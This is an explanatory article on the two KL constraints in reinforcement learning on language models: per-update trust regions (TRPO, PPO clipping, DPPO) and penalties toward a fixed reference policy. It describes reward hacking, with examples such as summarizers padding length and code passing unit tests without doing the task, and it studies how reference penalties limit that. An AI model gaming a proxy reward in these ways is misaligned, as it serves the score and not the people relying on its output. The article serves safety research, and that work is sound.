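# KL penalties for stable training and KL penalties against reward hacking: two constraints that are easily confused

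## What are the two KL constraints in reinforcement learning on language models?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, some procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use RL after a model has learned to imitate text, for instance to make its answers more helpful or its solutions to math problems more often correct. This training often includes two limits on how far the model may change. One keeps each adjustment small so that learning stays stable. The other discourages the model from ending up far from the model that RL started with, because the ratings are imperfect and, without this limit, the model may get high ratings by exploiting their mistakes. The two limits are easy to confuse because researchers usually express both with the same mathematical quantity, the Kullback–Leibler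 (KL) divergence, and many training runs use both at once.

### The training loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. RL researchers call $\pi$, the model's probability distribution over responses, a policy.

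Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The algorithm takes a batch of prompts from a data set, the policy generates responses to them, and a reward function scores each response. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. If four responses to one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly alone. The loop then repeats with new prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches.

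In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. For mathematics or programming, developers can often use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by matching the answer against a known one or by running unit tests. Both are proxy rewards, meaning that training maximizes them but they only approximate what the designers want.

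### Three policies

Three versions of the model matter in this loop, and they change at different rates.

| Policy | Symbol | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | $\pi_\theta$ | the model under training | at every gradient step |
| Rollout policy | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | the recent version that generated the current batch of responses | with every new batch |
| Reference policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | a frozen copy, usually of the model that RL started from | not at all, in the standard set-up |

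At the start of each round, the current policy and the rollout policy are identical. The algorithm may then take several gradient steps (small changes to the weights) on the same batch, and after the first step the current policy differs slightly from the rollout policy that wrote the responses. Lambert reports 16 steps per batch for DAPO, a published RL system for reasoning models. For Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, he reports 4 steps at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only 1 at 405 billion, where the developers wanted to keep training stable. When the next batch begins, the updated model generates the responses and becomes the new rollout policy.

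The policy being trained generates each response, and the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, is used only to compute the probability it would have given to the same tokens. The algorithm then compares the two policies' probabilities. Some developers replace the reference policy with a more recent copy during training, which is called a reference reset.

Different works use different names for the same policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses "current policy" for the rollout policy, and some descriptions of RL algorithms use "reference" for it as well. The safest way to identify a policy in a formula is to check when its weights last changed.

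### KL divergence

To limit how far a policy moves, one needs a measure of how far it has moved. Comparing weights would be a poor choice, since a small change in weights can alter behaviour a lot and a large one may alter it hardly at all. KL divergence compares the probabilities instead. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

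For each outcome, the formula takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under $P$. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. After some training, the current policy gives each of them 0.5. Then

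$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the arguments gives a different number for the same pair of policies:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap widens when one policy gives a response a probability near zero. If the reference policy had given B a probability of 0.001, the first figure would be 2.76 nats, and it would grow without limit as that probability shrank. The second could never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.

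The order of the arguments determines which changes produce a large KL divergence. With the current policy first, usually called the reverse KL in this setting, the divergence is an average over responses that the current policy produces. As Lambert explains, it is then large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. Dropping a response has a smaller effect. If the reference policy splits evenly between A and B and the current policy almost always answers A, the divergence is at most 0.69 nats. With the older policy first (the forward KL), the divergence is large where the newer policy gives little probability to responses that were likely under the older one. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, though people in the field often call it "KL distance".

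There are too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations estimate the reverse KL from samples. The current policy generates a response, and the algorithm subtracts the reference policy's log-probability for each token from the current policy's and adds up the differences. Small differences accumulate over a long response. If the current policy gave each of 200 tokens a probability 5 per cent higher than the reference policy did, the total would be $200 \times \ln 1.05$, or about 9.8 nats. The current policy would then be about 17,000 times more likely to generate that exact response.

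### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Distance from the starting model matters because of the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975. A statistic that tracks something valuable under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the statistic itself.

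Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or that harms it. For example, suppose people compare pairs of summaries, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains a summarizer to score well on that model. If the reward model gives slightly too much credit for length, this hardly matters among ordinary summaries, because most of the difference in score still comes from quality. But RL makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for their scores, and padding is an easy way to raise a score. After enough training, the summarizer may write long, repetitive summaries that score very well but that nobody would choose.

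*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found this bias toward length in real reward models. Researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested the reward models on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The trained summarizers did write longer summaries, which explained part of their success. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, so training had mostly improved quality, though it had also added some padding.

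The same researchers also trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, keeping some close to the starting model and letting others move much further from it, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. The researchers also saw over-optimization with ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts overlapping words, which shows that a reward does not have to be a learned model to be exploitable. Verifiable rewards can be exploited too. For example, a program can pass unit tests without doing what the tests were meant to check.

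Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a large reward model and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, but the proxy scores didn't show the decline.

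### The two constraints, and two errors

With these terms the two constraints take a line each:

- **Trust region:** within one update, the current policy may move only a little from the rollout policy, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \delta$.
- **Reference penalty:** over the whole run, each nat of divergence from the reference policy costs $\beta$ units of reward, so that training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

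The trust region comes from general RL research, where *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced it in this form. It limits how far each update moves the policy, because a batch of responses from the rollout policy is a reliable guide only to similar policies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of RLHF, replaces the explicit limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brought the reference penalty into the training of language models on human preferences, to keep the policy from moving too far from the original language model. The penalty's coefficient is $\beta$.

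The two-response example shows that one divergence is a poor guide to the other. Suppose the reference policy again gives B a probability of 0.1, training has already brought the rollout policy to 0.48, and one further update takes the current policy to 0.50. The divergence that the trust region limits is about 0.0008 nats, small enough for any sensible trust region to allow the update. The divergence that the reference penalty applies to is 0.51 nats, more than six hundred times as large.

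Whether the reference penalty discourages the move to 0.50 depends on $\beta$. Let the proxy reward be 1 for B and 0 for A. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty, so it scores 0.1. The current policy has an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of $0.51\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it scores about 0.45, so the move is worthwhile. At $\beta = 1$ it scores about −0.01, which is worse than the reference policy. The calculation is the same whether B is the better summary or a padded one that the reward model overrates. A reference penalty therefore limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without repairing the proxy, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it.

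One practical error that comes from confusing the two constraints is expecting the trust region to prevent reward hacking. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains that RLHF adds a reference penalty because a policy under clipping can still reach a reward-hacking region after enough rounds. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, add that clipping puts no hard bound on KL divergence even within an update, let alone on cumulative drift. PPO's limit on each update does make the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, as Gao and colleagues note, but it sets no fixed limit on the total.

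Shared vocabulary makes this error easier to make. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reference penalty a "trust-region penalty". The phrase is mathematically defensible because a penalty with a suitable coefficient is equivalent to a hard limit on divergence from the reference policy, which can be pictured as a region around that policy. But this region stays fixed for the whole run, whereas the trust region of an RL algorithm has a new centre with every batch.

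The other error is to choose $\beta$ only by how smoothly or quickly training runs. If a developer lowers $\beta$ and the reward climbs faster with no sign of instability, that doesn't show the penalty was unnecessary, because the climbing reward is the proxy, which had stopped agreeing with human judgment in the summarization experiment. Steady curves are good evidence of stable updates but weak evidence about reward hacking, which can also proceed smoothly. Detecting it takes a check outside the training reward, such as a gold reward or people reading the outputs. This matters in practice because, as Lambert observes, many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models on verifiable rewards have turned the KL penalty off entirely.

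## How do TRPO and PPO keep each update small, and why?

A batch of responses starts to go out of date as soon as training uses it, because each gradient step moves the current policy away from the rollout policy that wrote the responses. Generating responses is slow, so developers want to improve the policy as much as they can with each batch. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* says that TRPO and PPO both aim to take the biggest improvement step the current data allow without stepping so far that performance collapses.

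### What a batch can predict

Both algorithms weight each token by its advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after the policy chose it. For language models, developers often take the response's reward, subtract the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, and give every token in the response the result. Four responses that score 1, 2, 2 and 3 then have advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1. To estimate how a changed policy would do, the algorithm reweights the old tokens by a probability ratio:

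$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t(\theta)\,A_t\Big].$$

$L$ is the surrogate objective. Many papers write the ratio as $r_t$, though $r$ also stands for reward. If the current policy is 1.2 times as likely as the rollout policy to choose a token, that token's advantage is multiplied by 1.2. The surrogate's weakness is that it adjusts each token separately, as if the rollout policy were still generating the rest of the response.

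For example, suppose a response has two places where the policy could insert a worked example. The response earns a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one worked example and 0 otherwise. The rollout policy inserts one with probability 0.1 at each place, independently. Worked examples look very good in this batch because a response that has one rarely has two. The table compares the average reward the surrogate predicts with the reward the policy would actually get as training raises the probability at both places.

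| Probability at each place | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (rollout policy) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.12 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.18 |

The prediction is nearly exact for a small step. At 0.90, it exceeds the highest reward any response can earn, while the actual reward has returned to its starting value. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* points out more generally that the surrogate matches the true objective in value and slope at the rollout policy, but this match does not determine how large a step to take.

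### TRPO's limit and its guarantee

TRPO maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence from the rollout policy to the new one, $\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$. The average is over the situations in the batch (for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far). In the original experiments, neural networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games, and $\delta$ was 0.01 in the robot experiments.

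The limit comes from a theorem. Write $J$ for the true expected reward and $\hat{J}$ for the surrogate's prediction of it, as in the table. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C=\frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $s$ ranges over all situations, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the new policy equals the old one, the KL term is zero and the two sides are equal. Any policy that raises the right-hand side from there must also raise the true reward, so an algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side again and again never gets worse.

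The guarantee assumes exact advantages, but in practice they are estimated from samples. It also uses the largest divergence in any situation, including situations that don't appear in the batch. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, $C$ is 39,600, which would make the steps tiny. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint and the maximum with an average. The practical algorithm worked well, but the theorem no longer covers it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a weaker guarantee for average-KL limits, which bounds how much worse one update can make the policy.

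For language models the theory is looser still. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version without discounting for responses of up to $T$ tokens. It measures change by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound subtracts $2T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest total variation at any token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a shift of about 0.0007 at each token is enough to cancel a predicted gain of 1. The paper also gives a bound based on the average shift, which is tighter for long responses. The theory therefore gives good reason to limit movement away from the rollout policy, but it doesn't provide a usable value for the limit.

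### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs a fairly complicated procedure to solve its constrained problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient steps. Their main objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that interval. The minimum is then the more pessimistic of the two terms.

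Suppose a token has an advantage of +1, the rollout policy gave it a probability of 0.10, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The objective rises with the token's probability until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the minimum is the clipped term, which stays at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. If updates to other tokens have instead lowered the probability to 0.07, the unclipped term is 0.7 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

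With an advantage of −1, lowering the probability instead increases the objective, but only down to 0.08. If the probability has risen to 0.13, the unclipped term of −1.3 is below the clipped term of −1.2, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore removes a token's contribution to the gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours.

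Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The surrogate objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task it produced a policy far worse than random.

### Why clipping does not enforce a KL limit

Where the objective is flat, a token contributes no gradient, but its probability can still change. All tokens share the same weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can also push another's well past 0.12. Clipping doesn't limit the first gradient step on a batch, however large, because every ratio equals 1 when that gradient is computed. With only one step per batch, as in the largest Tülu 3 run, clipping therefore never acts, provided the software that generates the text and the software that trains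 on it compute the same probabilities.

Clipping also depends only on the token that the rollout policy sampled. Qi and colleagues note that the total variation at a position is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over all the tokens the rollout policy could have sampled there, so PPO in effect estimates that average from a single sample. This estimate is poor for language models because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though only about one per cent of the policy's probability has moved. But PPO does not clip a near-certain token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19 per cent of the probability has moved. The KL divergence at that position is then at least 0.18 nats, eighteen times the average that TRPO allowed in its robot experiments.

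*The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a bound on the KL divergence between the old and new policies that would hold if clipping kept every ratio inside the interval. This bound grows in proportion to response length. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, it is about 0.22 nats per token, or 223 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens, though it is tighter when the steps are small.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty toward the previous policy can reproduce the clipped objective's gradient exactly, if the penalty's coefficient varies from sample to sample. This coefficient is a step function that jumps at the edge of the clipping interval. Beyond that edge the clipped gradient is zero, so the penalty only cancels the push from the advantage and doesn't pull the policy back.

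### PPO's other version

The 2017 PPO paper also contains an explicit KL penalty:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_t A_t-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\Big].$$

PPO's KL penalty looks much like the reference penalty and uses the same symbol, $\beta$, but it measures divergence from the rollout policy. After each round of updates, the algorithm adjusts $\beta$ by comparing the average KL divergence from the rollout policy with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, $\beta$ doubles for the next round. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. With a target of 0.01 nats, a round that moves the policy by 0.02 doubles the coefficient, one that moves it by 0.005 halves it, and anything between about 0.0067 and 0.015 leaves it unchanged.

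Schulman and colleagues made the penalty coefficient $\beta$ adaptive because no single value worked well across problems, or even throughout one run. Its starting value hardly matters because it adapts within a few rounds. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this penalty implicitly defines a trust region, which the clipped objective does not. Clipping nevertheless scored higher in the robotics comparison (0.82 against 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty), and it became the standard.

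### Drift from the sampler

TRPO and PPO both assume that the probabilities with which the rollout policy chose its tokens are known. That assumption is now less reliable in large training systems, which usually generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate trainer. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they use different numerical precision and low-level code. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on a model trained with 60 eight-GPU machines, warns that this mismatch can crash a run several days in.

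Training agents adds a delay between generating a response and learning from it. An agent that fixes software or searches the web may take many steps to finish a task, and some tasks take far longer than others. Most of the hardware would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest task, so developers run generation and training at the same time (asynchronously). As a result, the trainer often learns from responses that an older version of the model wrote, and a single long response may come from several successive versions.

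Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems exactly. For each token, the log-probability under the trainer minus the log-probability under the inference engine is the sum of two parts:

- a numerical discrepancy, which is the difference between the two programs when both use the engine's weights
- a policy lag, which is how far the trainer's weights have moved since the engine last received a copy

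In their experiments, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant while the lag grew. The lag could compound, since a biased update enlarges the lag, which then biases the next update.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. With fresh responses at every step, test accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. When the inference engine kept its initial weights throughout, PPO ended at 0.0%. Its clip compared the current policy with the trainer's policy at the start of each batch, so the ratio returned to 1 with every batch and did not reflect the growing distance from the engine generating the responses. They think this explains why PPO had worked with stale responses in earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin. The models are small and an engine that never updates is an extreme case, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either.

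Qi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the comparison policy in a different test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. A PPO variant also collapsed when it calculated its ratio from probabilities recomputed by the trainer, a common practice in open-source code. A previously stable method collapsed too when the researchers made only that change.

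### Limiting the divergence itself

The stable method was Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues designed to fix PPO's single-sample test. DPPO estimates how far the whole distribution at a position has moved from the one the inference engine sampled from. It drops a token from the update if this divergence exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the token's ratio has already moved away from 1 in the direction its advantage favours. PPO also uses the second condition, so both methods keep updates that move the ratio back toward 1.

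Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory. A simpler version treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, so total variation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.15. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is too large, so DPPO blocks updates that would lower the probability further. The rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is well within the limit. The token that PPO would stop at 0.12 could rise to 0.25. A more detailed version, which tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately, performed about the same.

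The researchers also tested which updates cause the instability. Starting from an unstable algorithm, they blocked updates only for tokens that appeared in below-average responses and whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilized training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. When they blocked only falls of 0.8 or more, training still collapsed. They tentatively suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has learned.

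In larger tests, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than clipped baselines. Its score from a learned reward model also rose faster, though that score is only a proxy.

Other papers from 2026 propose further changes to these limits. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* questions whether the sampled token's ratio reliably shows if an update will increase the divergence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a response. *FlashREINFORCE* decides per response rather than per token, accepting or rejecting an agent's whole trajectory based on its average drift.

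### Masking tokens in production models

Developers of large models have mostly chosen simpler filters. One of these, IcePop, excludes a token if the trainer and the inference engine, using the same weights, assign it probabilities that differ by too large a factor. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes runs that crashed quickly without a correction and others that stayed stable for 600 gradient steps with IcePop, which excluded only one or two tokens in a thousand.

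*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model for coding and agent tasks that was trained with two different filters. For math, science and code problems, its developers combined IcePop with PPO's clip. IcePop excluded any token for which the trainer's probability was more than twice or less than half the engine's, and the clip let ratios range from 0.8 to 1.28. This objective has no reference penalty. Because they trained only on fresh responses, the PPO ratio should have stayed close to 1, which suggests that IcePop did most of the filtering.

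Agent training was asynchronous, and keeping every old version of the model to recompute its probabilities would have been impractical. The developers instead recorded each token's probability when the engine generated it, and divided the current policy's probability by the recorded one. This single ratio covers both the policy lag and the numerical discrepancy. If the ratio fell outside a fixed interval, they excluded the token from the update. This is stricter than PPO, which would keep a token whose gradient moves the policy back toward the old one. They also discarded any response whose oldest part came from a model too many versions behind.

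Evidence conflicts on truncated importance sampling, a rival correction that keeps every token, weights it by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, and caps the weight. It prevented crashes in the Ring-1T experiments but made training less stable in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues' results suggest a partial explanation. In their runs, importance sampling came close to normal training when the engine was merely imprecise but fell well behind when it was stale. A correction that works in one system may therefore fail in another, and a 600-step test can miss a crash that would come days later.

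### A comparison policy that keeps moving

All these methods measure distance from a policy that is itself updated during training. PPO's published pseudocode ends every round by copying the current weights into $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GLM-5's trainer sends new weights to the inference engine after a set number of updates. Li and colleagues also use the refresh as a safety measure. When the current policy has moved so far that a batch is worth less than half its size in fresh responses, their method gives the engine a new copy of the weights. This is the right response for stable learning, since the next batch will again describe the policy under training. But it reduces the measured distance by moving the comparison policy and leaves the current policy unchanged. If the token from the PPO example ends one round at 0.12, the incentive in the next round stops at 0.144, and nothing in the objective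 depends on its original value of 0.10.

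## What is a penalty toward a fixed reference policy meant to prevent?

A reference penalty makes the objective depend on the starting model throughout the run. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple formula, which shows what the penalty permits.

### The optimal penalized policy

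For each prompt, multiply the reference policy's probability for every response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy:

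$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\ln Z-\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

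In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.1, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.23 at $\beta=1$, 0.9996 at $\beta=0.1$, and 1 with no penalty.

An extra $\beta$ units of reward make a response $e$ times (about 2.7 times) more likely relative to the others. If the reference policy generates one response a million times more often than another, the rarer one needs $13.8\beta$ more reward to become equally likely. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, which preserves variety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives this as one of the penalty's purposes, describing the penalty as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten,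 so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

The formula contains no rollout policy, learning rate or number of updates. It describes the policy that fully successful training would reach, and a real run can stop short of that. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained a small model to write text that a sentiment classifier rated as positive, and estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. After two million continuations, the policies trained with PPO still earned much less than this, though longer training closed most of the gap.

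### Two reasons for the penalty

The idea is older than RLHF for large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu et al., 2016) trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then used RL to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. The rules described good music only incompletely, so the method kept a fixed copy of the network and penalized KL divergence from it. This was meant to let RL correct particular faults without erasing what the network had learned from real songs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that kept updates conservative by penalizing distance from the previous iteration's policy.

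The tutored networks almost stopped repeating notes excessively, a fault that had affected 63% of the original network's notes. A network trained on the rules alone also followed them, but the original network gave the notes that network chose an average probability of about 1 in 38, no higher than for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used the penalty partly to keep text fluent. In one task, people chose the most positive or most vivid continuation of a story. The researchers asked them to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore defined part of the task, and the penalty would have been necessary even if the reward model had predicted people's judgments of style perfectly.

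A separate reason is that a reward model is accurate only on some kinds of text, and as the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says the penalty keeps outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model has seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives over-optimization of the reward model as the reason for its penalty. Its reference policy had learned from human demonstrations, as had the models that produced most of its comparison data, so staying near the reference also meant staying near the reward model's training data. To restore abilities that RL had weakened, the developers instead mixed in some of the original training on ordinary text.

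If the reward model were accurate on every possible response, the penalty would not be needed to contain its errors, but it might still be needed to keep the output coherent. Fluent output is weak evidence that the penalty is containing reward errors, since a padded or flattering answer can also be fluent. New comparisons can also help with reward errors. In the 2019 experiments, collecting them while the policy was training mattered for summarization but made little difference for style.

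The penalty gives little protection against errors that the reference policy already makes often. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. It could exploit the reward by writing the one-letter molecule N or long chains of carbon, so they added penalties for both. Even then, the network trained with a KL penalty produced simpler molecules. More of them were valid (36%, up from 30%), but their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the original network, which already gave carbon a very high probability.

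### What a KL budget guarantees

Suppose the reference policy produces some kind of bad response with probability $p$, and the trained policy's KL divergence from it is at most $d$. Let $p'$ be the trained policy's probability of a bad response. Sorting all responses into two groups, bad and not bad, can't increase the divergence between the policies, so

$$d\;\ge\;p'\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

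The terms $p'\ln p'$ and $(1-p')\ln(1-p')$ add up to at least $-\ln 2$, and the remaining term with $\ln(1-p)$ only makes the right-hand side larger. Dropping it and rearranging gives

$$p'\;\le\;\frac{d+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

If the bad response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the bound is 0.12 at 1 nat and 0.77 at 10 nats. These bounds are only slightly looser than the exact solutions of the original inequality, which are 0.095 and 0.76.

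Budgets of this size are realistic. The style experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used KL targets of 6 nats for vividness and 10 for positivity. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250. At that distance, the bound allows any behavior that the reference policy produces with probability above about $e^{-250}$.

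Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The bound supports this for small KL budgets or extremely rare outcomes, but it depends on rarity only through its logarithm. Making a bad response a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, only halves the bound. Limiting total variation instead would be much worse, as Cohen and colleagues point out, because a limit of 0.1 would let the policy give a probability of 10% to a response that the reference policy would never produce.

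The KL budget is also an average over prompts. A policy could match the reference policy on 99% of prompts and diverge from it by 100 nats on each of the rest, for an average of only 1 nat.

A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ sets no explicit limit on divergence, but it implies one when the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective has a KL divergence of at most $1/\beta$, because its expected reward can't have risen by more than 1. The exact optimum is more constrained, since it can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this means a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy can reach at most 0.022, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats alone would allow it to reach 0.76.

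### Quantilizers limit each probability ratio

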